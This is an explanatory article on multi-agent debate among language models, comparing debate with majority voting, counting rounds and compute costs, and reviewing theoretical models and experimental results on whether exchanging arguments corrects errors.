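# Multi-agent debate as a way of checking answers: where it helps and why the gains level off after a few rounds

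## What a debate between language models is

Multi-agent debate is a method for getting more reliable answers out of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Several copies of a model, or several different models, answer the same question separately. Researchers call these copies or models agents. Each agent then receives the others' answers and reasoning and writes a revised answer. After one or more rounds of revision, the agents vote on the final answer or a judge decides it.

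A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question on different attempts, and a wrong answer is often as fluent as a right one. Disagreement among several attempts is at least a sign that some may be wrong. Debate is meant to make more use of that disagreement than taking a majority vote, by having models exchange reasons. The version that many later studies copy or test comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reported better accuracy in arithmetic, school math, chess and factual recall. Researchers have since argued over whether the gain comes from the exchange of reasons or from the vote. Others, drawing on an older proposal, hold that the proper use of debate is to supervise AI systems.

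### The basic procedure

In one example, Du and colleagues asked two agents, both copies of ChatGPT, how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Each agent first solved the problem without seeing the other's work. One set up the wrong equation and got 225. The other worked out that there were 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and got the correct total, 595.

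The program running the debate then pasted the solutions into each agent's next prompt, which is the only sense in which agents "read" each other's answers, and asked for an updated answer. The agent that had first answered 225 corrected its count of the rubies but not its rule for the emeralds, and gave 560. The other stayed at 595. The program pasted in the new answers and asked again, and both agents gave 595.

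An exchange is one step in which every agent reads the others' latest answers and revises its own. The treasure chest example took two exchanges. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes the procedure in general terms. A function takes the question and the previous answers and returns each agent's new answer. The experimenter applies this function a fixed number of times, and a voting function then returns the most common of the final answers. The agents may still disagree at that point, although Du and colleagues found that they usually agreed, sometimes on a wrong answer.

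Most of these steps have variants. The agents may be identical copies of one model, copies with different instructions ("you are a mathematician", "you are a lawyer"), or models from different companies. They may all revise at once or reply in turn. Each agent may also see only some of its peers, which Choi and colleagues call sparse debate.

### Peer debate and judged debate

The procedure above is peer debate, in which the agents revise their own answers and their vote or consensus is the result. In judged debate, the agents argue and a separate judge, either a human or a model, decides the result. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this form in 2018 for checking powerful AI systems.

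Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) ran one version of debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A proposer writes a solution, such as a program for a competitive programming problem, and argues for it. A critic decides whether it agrees with the solution and argues its own side. A weaker model, acting as judge, then reads the transcript and determines whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is consultancy, in which the proposer argues to the same judge without a critic.

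The two literatures share a name, but Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, describes their purposes as "related but distinct". Researchers who study peer debate measure whether the final answer is better, while those who study judged debate measure whether the judge's verdict is better. A debate can improve the verdict without improving the answer. Suppose the proposer's program is wrong, the critic finds an input on which it fails, and the judge rejects it. The debate has led the judge to the correct verdict, but nobody has produced a working program. Elasky and colleagues therefore score the judge's rulings, with equal weight on correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge who approves everything does badly.

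Evidence about one kind of debate therefore does not automatically apply to the other. If a simple vote does as well as peer debate on school math, we learn little from that about whether a critic would help a judge who cannot solve the problem alone.

### Counting rounds

Papers usually give the length of a debate in rounds, but they differ on what counts as round 1. Choi and colleagues give the independent answers the index 0 and treat a plain majority vote as a debate of zero rounds, so they count only the exchanges that follow. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for auditing experiments of this kind, and *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) both count the independent answers as round 1. In *The Cost of Consensus*, agents see their peers' reasoning only in rounds 2 and 3.

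Du and colleagues count rounds in two ways. Their figures label the independent answers "Round 1", but in their text "a round of debate" starts only after those answers. The "two rounds" behind most of their results could therefore mean one exchange or two. Their released code doesn't quite settle the question. The script that runs the school-math debates is set to two rounds and collects the independent answers in the first, which leaves one exchange. But the script that scores those debates opens a file labeled for three rounds, which would mean two exchanges. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated the experiment with the same prompts and took "two rounds" to mean two exchanges.

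| Source | Independent answers are | "Two rounds" means | Answers written by three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, figures | round 1 | one exchange | 6 |
| Du and colleagues, text | before round 1 | two exchanges | 9 |
| Huang and colleagues | before round 1 | two exchanges | 9 |
| Choi and colleagues | round 0 | two exchanges | 9 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | round 1 | one exchange | 6 |
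| Bertalanič and Fortuna | round 1 | one exchange | 6 |

A difference of one matters because most debates in this literature are only one to four exchanges long. Du and colleagues report that accuracy stopped rising after four rounds, which could mean three exchanges or four, depending on how rounds are counted. Counting in exchanges at least makes this uncertainty visible.

### What a debate costs

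A debate among N agents begins with N independent answers, and each exchange adds N more. A debate of T exchanges therefore requires N(T + 1) generations, where a generation is one piece of text that a model writes in response to a prompt. For example, three agents debating for two exchanges produce nine generations, compared with three for a vote among the same agents and one for a single answer.

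The number of generated answers understates the computation a debate needs, because the model also has to process everything in its prompt. If each of N agents sees only its peers' latest answers, the agents process a total of N(N − 1) answers in each exchange, which is six for three agents and ninety for ten. If the whole conversation stays in the prompt, as it does in the code from Du and colleagues, the total also grows with each exchange. Including their own earlier answers, three agents then process a total of nine answers in the first exchange and eighteen in the second.

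Sajjadi Mohammadabadi turns this into an exchange rate between debates and votes. The unit is the token, the word or fragment of a word in which models process text. Take one ordinary attempt at the question, prompt and answer together, and let r be the answer's share of its tokens. In the notation used here, a debate whose agents see only the latest peer answers costs as much as

N(T + 1) + TN(N − 1)r

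independent attempts. With three agents, two exchanges, and prompts as long as answers (r = ½), that is 9 + 6 = 15. If the agents keep the full history, the second term becomes ½N²T(T + 1)r and the total rises to 22.5. The first version grows in a straight line with the number of exchanges, the second with its square.

Debate uses more tokens than the number of generations suggests, because agents also read each other's answers. In an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debated multiple-choice questions over two exchanges. They produced 15 generations per question but used 19,571 tokens, about as many as 22 independent attempts. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran ten copies of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard arithmetic word problems. In the last round, the debating agents wrote about as much as agents that revised alone (2,428 tokens against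 2,336), but their prompts were five times as long (15,812 tokens against 3,060), even though the experimenters had cut each peer's reasoning to 140 tokens.

### What to compare a debate with

Comparing a debate with a single answer takes the least compute. This comparison can show whether the whole procedure has an effect, but not which part is responsible, because a debate adds extra attempts, a second look and a vote as well as an argument.

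To measure the effect of a second look by itself, experimenters let one model revise its own answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave ten agents the same request to revise as the debaters received, but showed them no peer answers, and then had them vote. On the arithmetic problems, a single answer from Qwen2.5-7B was right 25.6% of the time, the debate 58.8%, and the agents that revised alone 61.0%. The improvement in that experiment therefore did not require the peers' arguments.

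A majority vote takes the most common answer among several independent ones, with no discussion, so researchers can use it to measure the effect of extra attempts alone. When all the answers come from one model, they call it self-consistency. Choi and colleagues, who credit voting with most of the gain from debate, count the debating agents' first answers before any exchange, so their vote requires no additional generations. They compare that count with the one at the end, and any difference between the two arose during the exchanges.

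That vote uses much less computation than the debate, however, so if the debate wins, a larger vote might have won too. The remaining comparison therefore gives the vote the same amount of computation as the debate. Huang and colleagues show how much this matters. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, their debate with three agents and two exchanges scored 83.0%, slightly above a vote among three answers (82.5%) but well below a vote among nine (88.2%).

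Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states that debate can be credited with a gain over another method only if that method had at least as much of the resource being compared, such as generations or tokens. A gain can be ruled out if another method did as well with no more of that resource. By that standard, the nine-answer vote is strong evidence against a gain from debate in the setup that Huang and colleagues tested. The vote uses as many generations as the debate and should use considerably fewer tokens, because no model has to read another's answers.

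"The same amount of computation" can mean several things, so a claim that two methods used the same amount is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Huang and colleagues matched the number of responses. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) matched the number of tokens that models use for reasoning, and found that single agents did as well as multi-agent systems or better. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026), estimated running time, including the time the hardware needs to move a model's weights, and found that debate scored 1.3 percentage points higher than voting when the running times were comparable. The studies also used different tasks and models, so the choice of measure is only one possible reason their results disagree.

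### Questions whose answers can be checked

All of these comparisons require knowing which answers are right. A verifiable question has an answer that anyone can check against a fixed standard, such as a number, a passing test or a valid proof. Examples include the arithmetic problems in Du and colleagues and the tasks in Elasky and colleagues. The latter are 976 programming problems with tests and 120 grid puzzles whose solutions must match a hidden target exactly.

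The 50 questions that Qian took from a survey of political and social opinion have no reference answer, so Qian could measure whether the agents changed position but not whether the new position was better.

Many tasks fall in between. Du and colleagues asked models for short biographies of computer scientists and had ChatGPT compare them with facts from Wikipedia. The facts were fixed, but ChatGPT could make mistakes in the comparison. Majority voting also doesn't work well on such a task, because two biographies are rarely the same. They left out the majority vote for that reason, but they also left it out for their multiple-choice knowledge test, where votes are easy to count.

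Many researchers who use verifiable questions care more about questions whose answers can't be verified. Elasky and colleagues, for example, are interested in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where developers train models largely on ratings from people or other models because no test exists. On such tasks, an experimenter would struggle to tell whether a judge reached the right verdict or was misled by a persuasive argument. With code, the experimenter has test results that the judge does not see, and can count how often the judge approved a faulty program.

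Debate is easiest to study on questions whose answers can be tested, but it is least needed there because anyone who has the tests can run them. Elasky and colleagues call the transfer to domains where answers are harder to verify a hypothesis, and Qian gives a reason to take that caution seriously. On a verifiable question, unlike an opinion question, an agent can check a flawed argument against the answer, which may draw the discussion toward whoever is right or toward whoever sounds most confident.

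## The view that exchanging arguments corrects errors

Researchers who credit the exchange of arguments think debate can overcome two limits of voting. Voting can only select among answers the agents have already given, and it gives a careful derivation the same weight as a lucky guess. In a debate, an agent that reads a peer's working may find the step where its own went wrong. One agent with a good argument could persuade a mistaken majority, and agents that all began with wrong answers could still work out the right one together.

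### The original results

Du and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. Most of their debates had three agents and two rounds. They used 100 questions each from arithmetic (expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27), GSM8K (school math), and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge). In the results below, "reflection" means a single agent criticized its own answer and revised it.

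| Task | Single answer | Reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| School math (%) | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Strength of chess moves (engine score) | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | none | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |
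| Legality of chess moves (%) | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | none | 45.2 ± 2.9 |

For the tasks with 100 questions, nearly all the margins of error match one standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically strays by luck. On arithmetic, debate beat the vote by 12.8 points, about two and a half times the combined standard error of the two scores. Debate's margin of error was 2.3 points, smaller than the 3.9 that 100 questions would normally give. Using 3.9 instead, the lead is still about twice the combined error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

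The school-math result is much weaker. Debate beat the vote by four questions out of 100, with a combined standard error of about five points. This fits the later test by Huang and colleagues, where debate and a three-answer vote finished half a point apart. Debate's lead over a single answer was larger, at eight points, but that is still only about one and a half standard errors. On MMLU, the gain over a single answer was 7.2 points with a combined standard error of 6.6, and the test included no vote for comparison.

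The reflection column is probably the table's best evidence that exchanging arguments corrects errors. When a single agent reviewed its own answers, accuracy fell on school math and MMLU, while debate raised it on both. Seeing peers' answers may therefore have helped in a way that rereading alone did not. But the debate also used three agents instead of one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the exchange.

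Newer models have long surpassed the 2023 models' scores on these tests. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), a single agent scored 90.8% on MMLU. The best debate setup, with seven agents, scored 92.6% and used almost six times as many tokens. On CUAD, a set of questions about legal contracts, debate lowered accuracy from 83.4% to about 80%. When a single agent is right nine times out of ten, debate has few errors left to correct, so the 2023 gains are a poor guide to what debate would add on the same tests today.

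### How an agent's error gets corrected

In the treasure chest problem, the agent that first answered 225 had written the number of emeralds as 2(x − 35), where x was the number of rubies. It had settled on 40 rubies by trial and error. After reading its peer's solution, it calculated the number of rubies from the question but still subtracted 35 when counting emeralds, getting 2 × 140 − 35 = 245 instead of 280. In the second exchange it gave the right total, explaining only that it agreed with the other agent.

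The first revision looks like checking, since the agent recalculated a quantity from the question, but the second may have been copying. A vote on the original answers would have tied between 225 and 595.

In one MMLU question, one agent persuaded two others. Each face of a cube has a positive integer on it, and each corner has the product of the numbers on the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the face numbers. The three agents first answered 18, 1001 and 31. The corner total equals the product of the three sums of opposite faces, and 1001 = 7 × 11 × 13, so the face numbers must add up to 7 + 11 + 13 = 31. After one exchange, all three agents answered 31.

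Du and colleagues also found debates that began with no right answer. In one, ChatGPT and Google's Bard tried to work out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute if the computer restarts 40% of the way through. The restart takes 20 minutes, and the download must then start again from the beginning. ChatGPT included the 40 minutes already spent but did not account for downloading the whole file again, and answered 120 minutes. Bard calculated that a full download takes 100 minutes, but then went wrong and gave 100 as its final answer. After reading Bard's reply, ChatGPT added 40, 20 and 100 and got the correct answer, 160.

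A vote between 120 and 100 could not have produced 160, so cases like this are the most direct support for the view. Du and colleagues report many such cases but give no count, and their appendix also contains debates that ended on a wrong answer. We can't tell how much of the average gain comes from corrections like this one without knowing how often debate corrects an error, how often it ends on a wrong answer, and how often an agent would have found its mistake by trying again alone.

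Correction also depends on agents evaluating each other's answers instead of just accepting them. Du and colleagues described their agents as relatively "agreeable" and suspected that training chatbots to follow instructions was partly responsible. They compared two prompts. One asked agents to update their answers based on the others' opinions, and the other asked them to use those opinions as additional advice. The second prompt made the agents more stubborn, so they took longer to agree, but their final answers were better.

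Longer debates helped on arithmetic only up to the fourth round. Du and colleagues noticed that in long debates the models sometimes failed to process the whole discussion and focused mostly on the most recent replies. They expected better models, or summaries of the earlier rounds, to reduce this problem.

Du and colleagues also conceded a more serious problem. Agents that agreed on a wrong answer would still confidently affirm it, and when every copy of the model gave the same answer from the start, it was very hard to talk any of them out of it. The researchers saw this resistance as a possible way to measure how sure a model is of a fact. It also suggests that debate is least able to correct the errors that all the copies share.

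### Why a model may not correct itself

One argument for debate is that a model often can't reliably find its own mistakes. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They write that once a model has become confident in an answer, it fails to produce new ideas by reflecting on it, even if the answer is wrong. They call this "Degeneration-of-Thought". To demonstrate it, they forced models through five rounds of either reflection or debate and checked by hand whether each answer disagreed with the one before. Models that reflected alone seldom disagreed with their previous answers.

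The proposed remedy is a judged debate. One debater gives an answer, a second has instructions to disagree with it, and a judge decides after each iteration whether the debate has produced a solution. The debate runs for at most three iterations, and in the main experiments all three roles use the same model.

In one of their examples, the question is how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around the outside of another circle with three times its radius. The answer is four, because the trip around the large circle adds one revolution to the three given by the ratio of the circumferences. GPT-3.5 gave the tempting answer of three, and its response after reflection expressed confidence in it. In the debate, the opposing agent raised the extra revolution, and the judge accepted four as the answer.

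On 200 trick questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with reflection, 29.5% with a majority vote and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 scored 51.0% without debate. At this sample size, debate's lead over the majority vote is about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive at best.

The choice of questions may also explain part of the result. Liang and colleagues selected questions whose obvious answer is usually wrong, which favors an agent told to contradict the obvious answer. The judge may also favor that agent. When the judge and both debaters were GPT-4, the judge sided with the opposing debater on 124 of 200 translations and with the first debater on 67. Liang and colleagues think this tendency contributes to the improvement, because the first debater tends to make the mistakes on difficult tasks.

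The same format did badly on more ordinary questions. In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on five benchmarks, and it scored below a single answer on four of them. On one of those four, it scored 71.7%, compared with 81.6% for a single answer. They suspect that always giving the wrong side an equal hearing also gives it an equal chance to persuade the judge.

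Liang and colleagues found that some instruction to disagree improved translations, but telling the debaters to disagree on every point did not give the best results. Translation quality was highest after the first iteration and fell when the experimenters forced the debate to continue. Human ratings also fell when debaters were added, from 3.69 out of 5 with two to 3.49 with four, and the debaters tended to forget one another's views as the text grew longer.

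A later experiment makes it less clear that feedback from another model works better than self-reflection. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on questions about cultural norms. Both did better than they had alone in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of 7.05%, but both beat self-reflection in only 9. When a larger model judged the debate, the result beat self-reflection in 20 settings, so in many of them the advantage over self-reflection appeared only with the judge.

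### When debate should beat the vote

Hu and colleagues also tried to prove that debate can do better than voting. In their model, each agent interprets the question through a "latent concept", meaning an underlying idea of what the question is about and how to approach it. One concept, θ*, is the true one. An agent that reads its peers' responses updates its belief in each concept θ by Bayes' rule:

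P(θ | question, responses) ∝ P(question | θ) × P(θ) × the product of P(response | θ) over all agents

The central idea of this view is that a strong argument can outweigh the number of agents who disagree with it. Suppose an agent initially finds a right and a wrong interpretation equally likely. Two peers give vague responses that are each twice as likely under the wrong interpretation, and a third gives a clear derivation that is ten times as likely under the right one. The odds in favor of the right interpretation become 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5 to 1, although the peers would have voted two to one against it.

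The theorem states that the majority after the debate is more likely to be right than the majority before it. It rests on these assumptions:

- Once an agent has adopted a concept, its response depends only on that concept and on the agent itself.
- The true concept is more likely than any other to lead to the correct answer, and the question is more likely to arise under it.
- Every agent gives every concept at least some initial probability.
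- Given the concept, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one of the first responses fits the true concept better than any other concept. This response is the "seed" from which correct reasoning spreads.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that independence fails if agents copy one another or share strong biases. Debate makes copying likely, and using instances of a single model makes shared biases likely.

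The seed is not always enough either. If the clear derivation in the example were only three times as likely under the right interpretation, the odds would be 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 to 1, and reading the responses would make the agent less likely to be right. According to the proof, any seed pushes beliefs toward the truth from one round to the next. But the earlier steps compare a set of responses that has a seed with a set that doesn't, which does not show how beliefs change between rounds.

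The proof can also underestimate the accuracy of voting. It treats the first majority as about as likely to be right as the average agent, with a difference that becomes negligible in large groups. But a majority can be more accurate than its members, which is the main reason to hold a vote. If seven independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 71% of the time, and the advantage grows with more agents. Debate would have to improve on the average agent's accuracy by more than those 11 points to beat the vote. The theorem is therefore better read as a description of how debate could help than as a guarantee.

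Choi and colleagues reach a different result using a model in which exchanges among similar agents leave expected accuracy unchanged. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two results are compatible because debate corrects errors when there is a sound response to build on, but mostly redistributes existing opinions when the agents are symmetric. In practice, whether debate corrects errors seems to depend on whether right arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones, because a sound response can be present and still be no more persuasive than the others.

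### The gains in practice, and when to stop

The experiments by Hu and colleagues had mixed results. Seven agents debated for up to ten exchanges, mostly on tasks that required judging other models' responses. Debate beat a vote among seven answers in 15 of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark, tied in one and lost in six. The average gain was only about 0.3 percentage points. The largest loss was 7.8 points, for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about sports.

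Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the highest single-answer score on most of the six benchmarks, improved with debate on all of them, by about two points on average. Stronger models may be better at recognizing a good argument, which would support the use of debate. But most of the individual gains are within the margins of error, and the vote used far less computation.

The agents tended to settle on the same answer. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, their first answers were spread out, but after two exchanges usually either all seven agents were right or none were. Hu and colleagues built a stopping rule on this pattern. After each exchange, they count how many agents are right on each question and fit the counts with a distribution that can peak at both ends. They then compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions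 before and after the exchange. The debate stops when this gap stays below 0.05 for two exchanges in a row.

The rule ended debates after two to eight exchanges and lowered accuracy by at most about one point compared with running all ten. For Gemini, always stopping after three exchanges gave accuracy within about 0.6 points of the rule's on every benchmark. Counting the correct agents requires knowing the correct answers, so the rule can help choose a debate length from a sample of questions with known answers, but it can't be used to check whether a debate on a new question has reached the right answer.

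### Training models to debate

If models defer too easily or make poor use of their peers' reasoning, training might help. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment (MACA) in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small model debate a question for one exchange. The most successful versions then use the majority answer in place of an answer key, training the model to favor the full reasoning of agents that ended in the majority over that of agents that did not.

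Llama-8B's debate accuracy rose from 32.8% to 59.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 74.0% to 81.9% on GSM8K. Training the same model only to imitate the majority's solutions brought it to just 34.1% on MATH, so learning from the contrast with rejected reasoning seems to matter.

However, much of the improvement appears without any debate. Llama-8B's single-answer accuracy on MATH rose from 22.9% to 46.0%, a gain of 23 points, compared with 27 for the debate. On GSM8K after training, the exchange raised the average Llama-8B agent's accuracy from 77.7% to 81.2%, and the final vote raised it to 83.0%. For Phi-4B, the exchange added 1.2 points to the average and the vote another 6.6.

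Debate may also be useful as training data. Samanta and colleagues compared MACA, which trains models on debates, with the same kind of preference training based on a vote taken before any exchange. MACA produced larger gains in all eight combinations of model and test, including 17.1 points against 3.7 for Llama-8B on MATH. A different training method based on the first vote did slightly better than MACA in two of the eight. The debate-trained models were also given their peers' solutions during training, so the comparison doesn't show whether the better majority or the extra context produced the larger gains.

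Samanta and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, and some of the improvement came from models learning to finish within that limit. For Qwen-2B on GSM8K, the share of replies with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. They report that the gains persisted without the limit. They also concede that the method needs a model competent enough for its majority to be informative, that it may amplify the model's existing biases, and that it does not directly check the intermediate steps. Training therefore reinforces a wrong answer when the majority agrees on it.

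## The view that voting does most of the work

Majority voting improves accuracy without discussion, and some researchers think it accounts for most of the apparent gains from debate. Suppose three agents answer a question independently, and each is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With five such agents, the figure rises to 83.7%.

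The agents don't even have to be right more often than wrong. If each gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong answers 20% of the time each, the right answer will still win most large votes, because the errors are spread out. Choi and colleagues prove that when independent agents favor the right answer over every alternative, the vote's chance of finding it approaches 1 as the group grows. For agents that are each right with probability p, where p is above ½, they show that a vote among N of them succeeds with probability at least

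1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

This guarantee is weak for small groups. For five agents at 70% it promises only 33%, far below the true 83.7%.

Voting can also lower accuracy. On a question with two options, three agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. These calculations all assume that the agents' errors are independent, which is only partly true of copies of one model.

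### Seven tasks with and without exchanges

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate adds to a vote on the agents' first answers. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and, separately, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 to 300 questions per task. The tasks included arithmetic, GSM8K, two subjects from MMLU and a test of commonsense knowledge. The agents also chose the most plausible continuation of a passage in HellaSwag and the more helpful or less harmful of two texts in HH-RLHF.

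The debates had three layouts. In one, every agent saw all the answers. In a sparse version, each agent saw only its neighbors' answers. In a centralized version, one agent combined the others' answers into a new one. Each debate ran for two, three or five exchanges, making nine setups in all.

Across the seven tasks, the vote averaged 76.9% with Qwen, compared with 73.8% for the best debate setup and 72% for a single agent. With Llama, the vote averaged 72.4%, the best debate setup 69.9% and a single agent 62%. The comparison in the table below favors debate more, because it uses the best of the nine debate setups for each task.

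| Task | Qwen, vote (%) | Qwen, best debate (%) | Llama, vote (%) | Llama, best debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 99.0 | 84.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 |
| School math (GSM8K) | 94.0 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
| Professional medicine | 79.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Formal logic | 54.0 | 55.6 | 51.6 | 52.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.3 | 81.3 | 69.3 | 67.7 |
| Commonsense | 83.0 | 85.7 | 78.0 | 75.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 48.7 | 50.7 | 49.7 | 54.0 |

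At least one debate setup beat the vote on five tasks with Qwen and on two with Llama. Most of these wins were by only a few questions: eight out of 300 on commonsense, six out of 272 on medicine, and two out of 126 on formal logic with Qwen. The largest was 13 out of 300, for Llama on HH-RLHF, where debate and the vote both scored close to chance.

With Qwen, the vote's lead comes entirely from the two math tasks. On the other five, the vote averaged 69.1%, while two exchanges in which every agent saw every answer averaged 70.3%. With Llama, the vote also led on those five tasks, by 66.1% to 64.7%. The exchanges rarely raised accuracy much above that of the first vote, and on math they usually lowered it, but the results don't show that voting is better everywhere.

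Choi and colleagues also found a reason to distrust some earlier comparisons. A program has to extract the final answer from each agent's text, and it can miss a correct answer written in an unexpected format. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with the extraction method from Du and colleagues, debate got 75.3% and the vote got 67.0%. When Choi's team told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, the vote got 94.0% and debate got 88.7%. Some of the gains that researchers credited to debate may therefore come from answers that became easier for the program to extract.

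### Why exchanges may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for these results. They represent an agent's belief as a list of counts, one for each possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the only wrong one gives the right answer with probability 3/5.

More formally, the agent first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over such sets, and then draws its answer using those probabilities. If αₖ is the count for answer k, the overall chance of giving that answer is

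P(answer k) = αₖ / (α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K)

In each exchange, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each. Let S be the total of its counts before the exchange and p its probability of giving the right answer. It starts with Sp counts for the right answer. If the agents it reads are also right with probability p on average, they add np more in expectation. The expected new belief is therefore

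(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

In the example, an agent with counts of 3 and 2 expects five answers to split 3 to 2, which would bring its counts to 6 and 4 and leave its belief at 0.6. If all five answers are right, the counts become 8 and 2, and its belief rises to 0.8. If only one is right, they become 4 and 6, and its belief falls to 0.4. The agent's average belief over all possible splits, weighted by how likely each is, stays at 0.6.

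Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. One example is the share of red balls in Pólya's urn, where someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The share can drift far from its starting value, but nobody can predict the direction. In a debate that works like this, discussion moves some groups toward the right answer and others away from it, and the two effects cancel on average.

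The proof requires that the agents whose answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as that agent. This holds for identical agents that all see one another, but it can fail in the sparse layout, where the agents form a ring. Suppose four agents start with counts of 1 and 1, and only one gives the right answer. The agent opposite doesn't see that answer, so its belief falls to 1/5, while the other three move to 2/5. Its neighbors are now more likely to be right than it is, so its belief should rise in the next exchange. But the expected rise equals the combined expected fall in its two neighbors' beliefs, so the group's expected average doesn't change.

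### Whether the counting model fits real debates

This model's main weakness is that it counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. A careful derivation and a lucky guess count equally. The model assumes that agents can't tell good reasons from bad ones, so it is unsurprising that reading more reasons doesn't help them on average. Hu and colleagues proved the opposite result by letting one strong argument outweigh several weak ones. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how real language models respond to arguments.

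Some debates do look like vote counting, or worse. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three agents had to name the feeling of having fun. Two answered "pleasure" and one "laughter". After reading one another's answers, all three switched, which made "laughter" the majority answer although no agent had offered a new fact.

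Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, tested whether models respond to the reasoning itself. They built pairs of peer explanations, one leading to the right answer and one to a wrong one, from debates whose first answers included both. They removed every stated answer, matched the explanations in length, and measured how each one changed an agent's odds of choosing the right answer. For Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, on two tests, agents always favored the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. The average difference in log-odds was between 2.0 and 5.5, so even the smallest average difference means the odds were about seven times higher after the correct reasoning.

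This is good evidence that the counting model leaves something out. Zhao and colleagues add it to the model as extra counts for answers whose supporting evidence an agent finds convincing. The extra counts raise the agent's belief in the right answer only if the right answer's share of them is larger than that belief already was. The agent above has counts of 6 and 4 after an exchange, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. That belief rises to 0.67 if the agent gives two extra counts to the right answer, but falls to 0.58 if it gives one to each answer. A debate can therefore do harm even when the agents find right and wrong arguments equally convincing.

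Choi and colleagues checked their own model by tracking the five agents' average accuracy from round to round, which they describe as essentially flat. On arithmetic, the average Qwen agent scored 54.0% in round 1 and between 48.6% and 49.4% in the next four rounds. But a single Qwen agent scored 81.4% on the same task. Choi and colleagues call the independent answers round 0, so round 1 is presumably the first exchange. If so, the average agent's accuracy fell 27 points before the flat part began. On GSM8K, the corresponding fall was from 87.1% to 77.4%.

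On math, the first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy more than a martingale would predict. Choi and colleagues limited replies to 512 tokens, so some of the loss could come from replies that were cut off. Results also varied by task, with Llama's agents losing eight to ten points on the two math tasks but gaining four on commonsense questions and six on HH-RLHF.

They ran a more direct test on the formal logic questions. They repeated the same exchange five times and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy just before the exchange. In six such comparisons, the difference was at most 2.3 points. This fits the model better, but the test covers only one task and the sparse layout.

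The accuracy of the majority vote can fall even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose five independent agents are each right 60% of the time. Their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If they all adopt the first answer of one randomly chosen agent during the debate, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy drops to 60% because all five votes now repeat one agent's answer.

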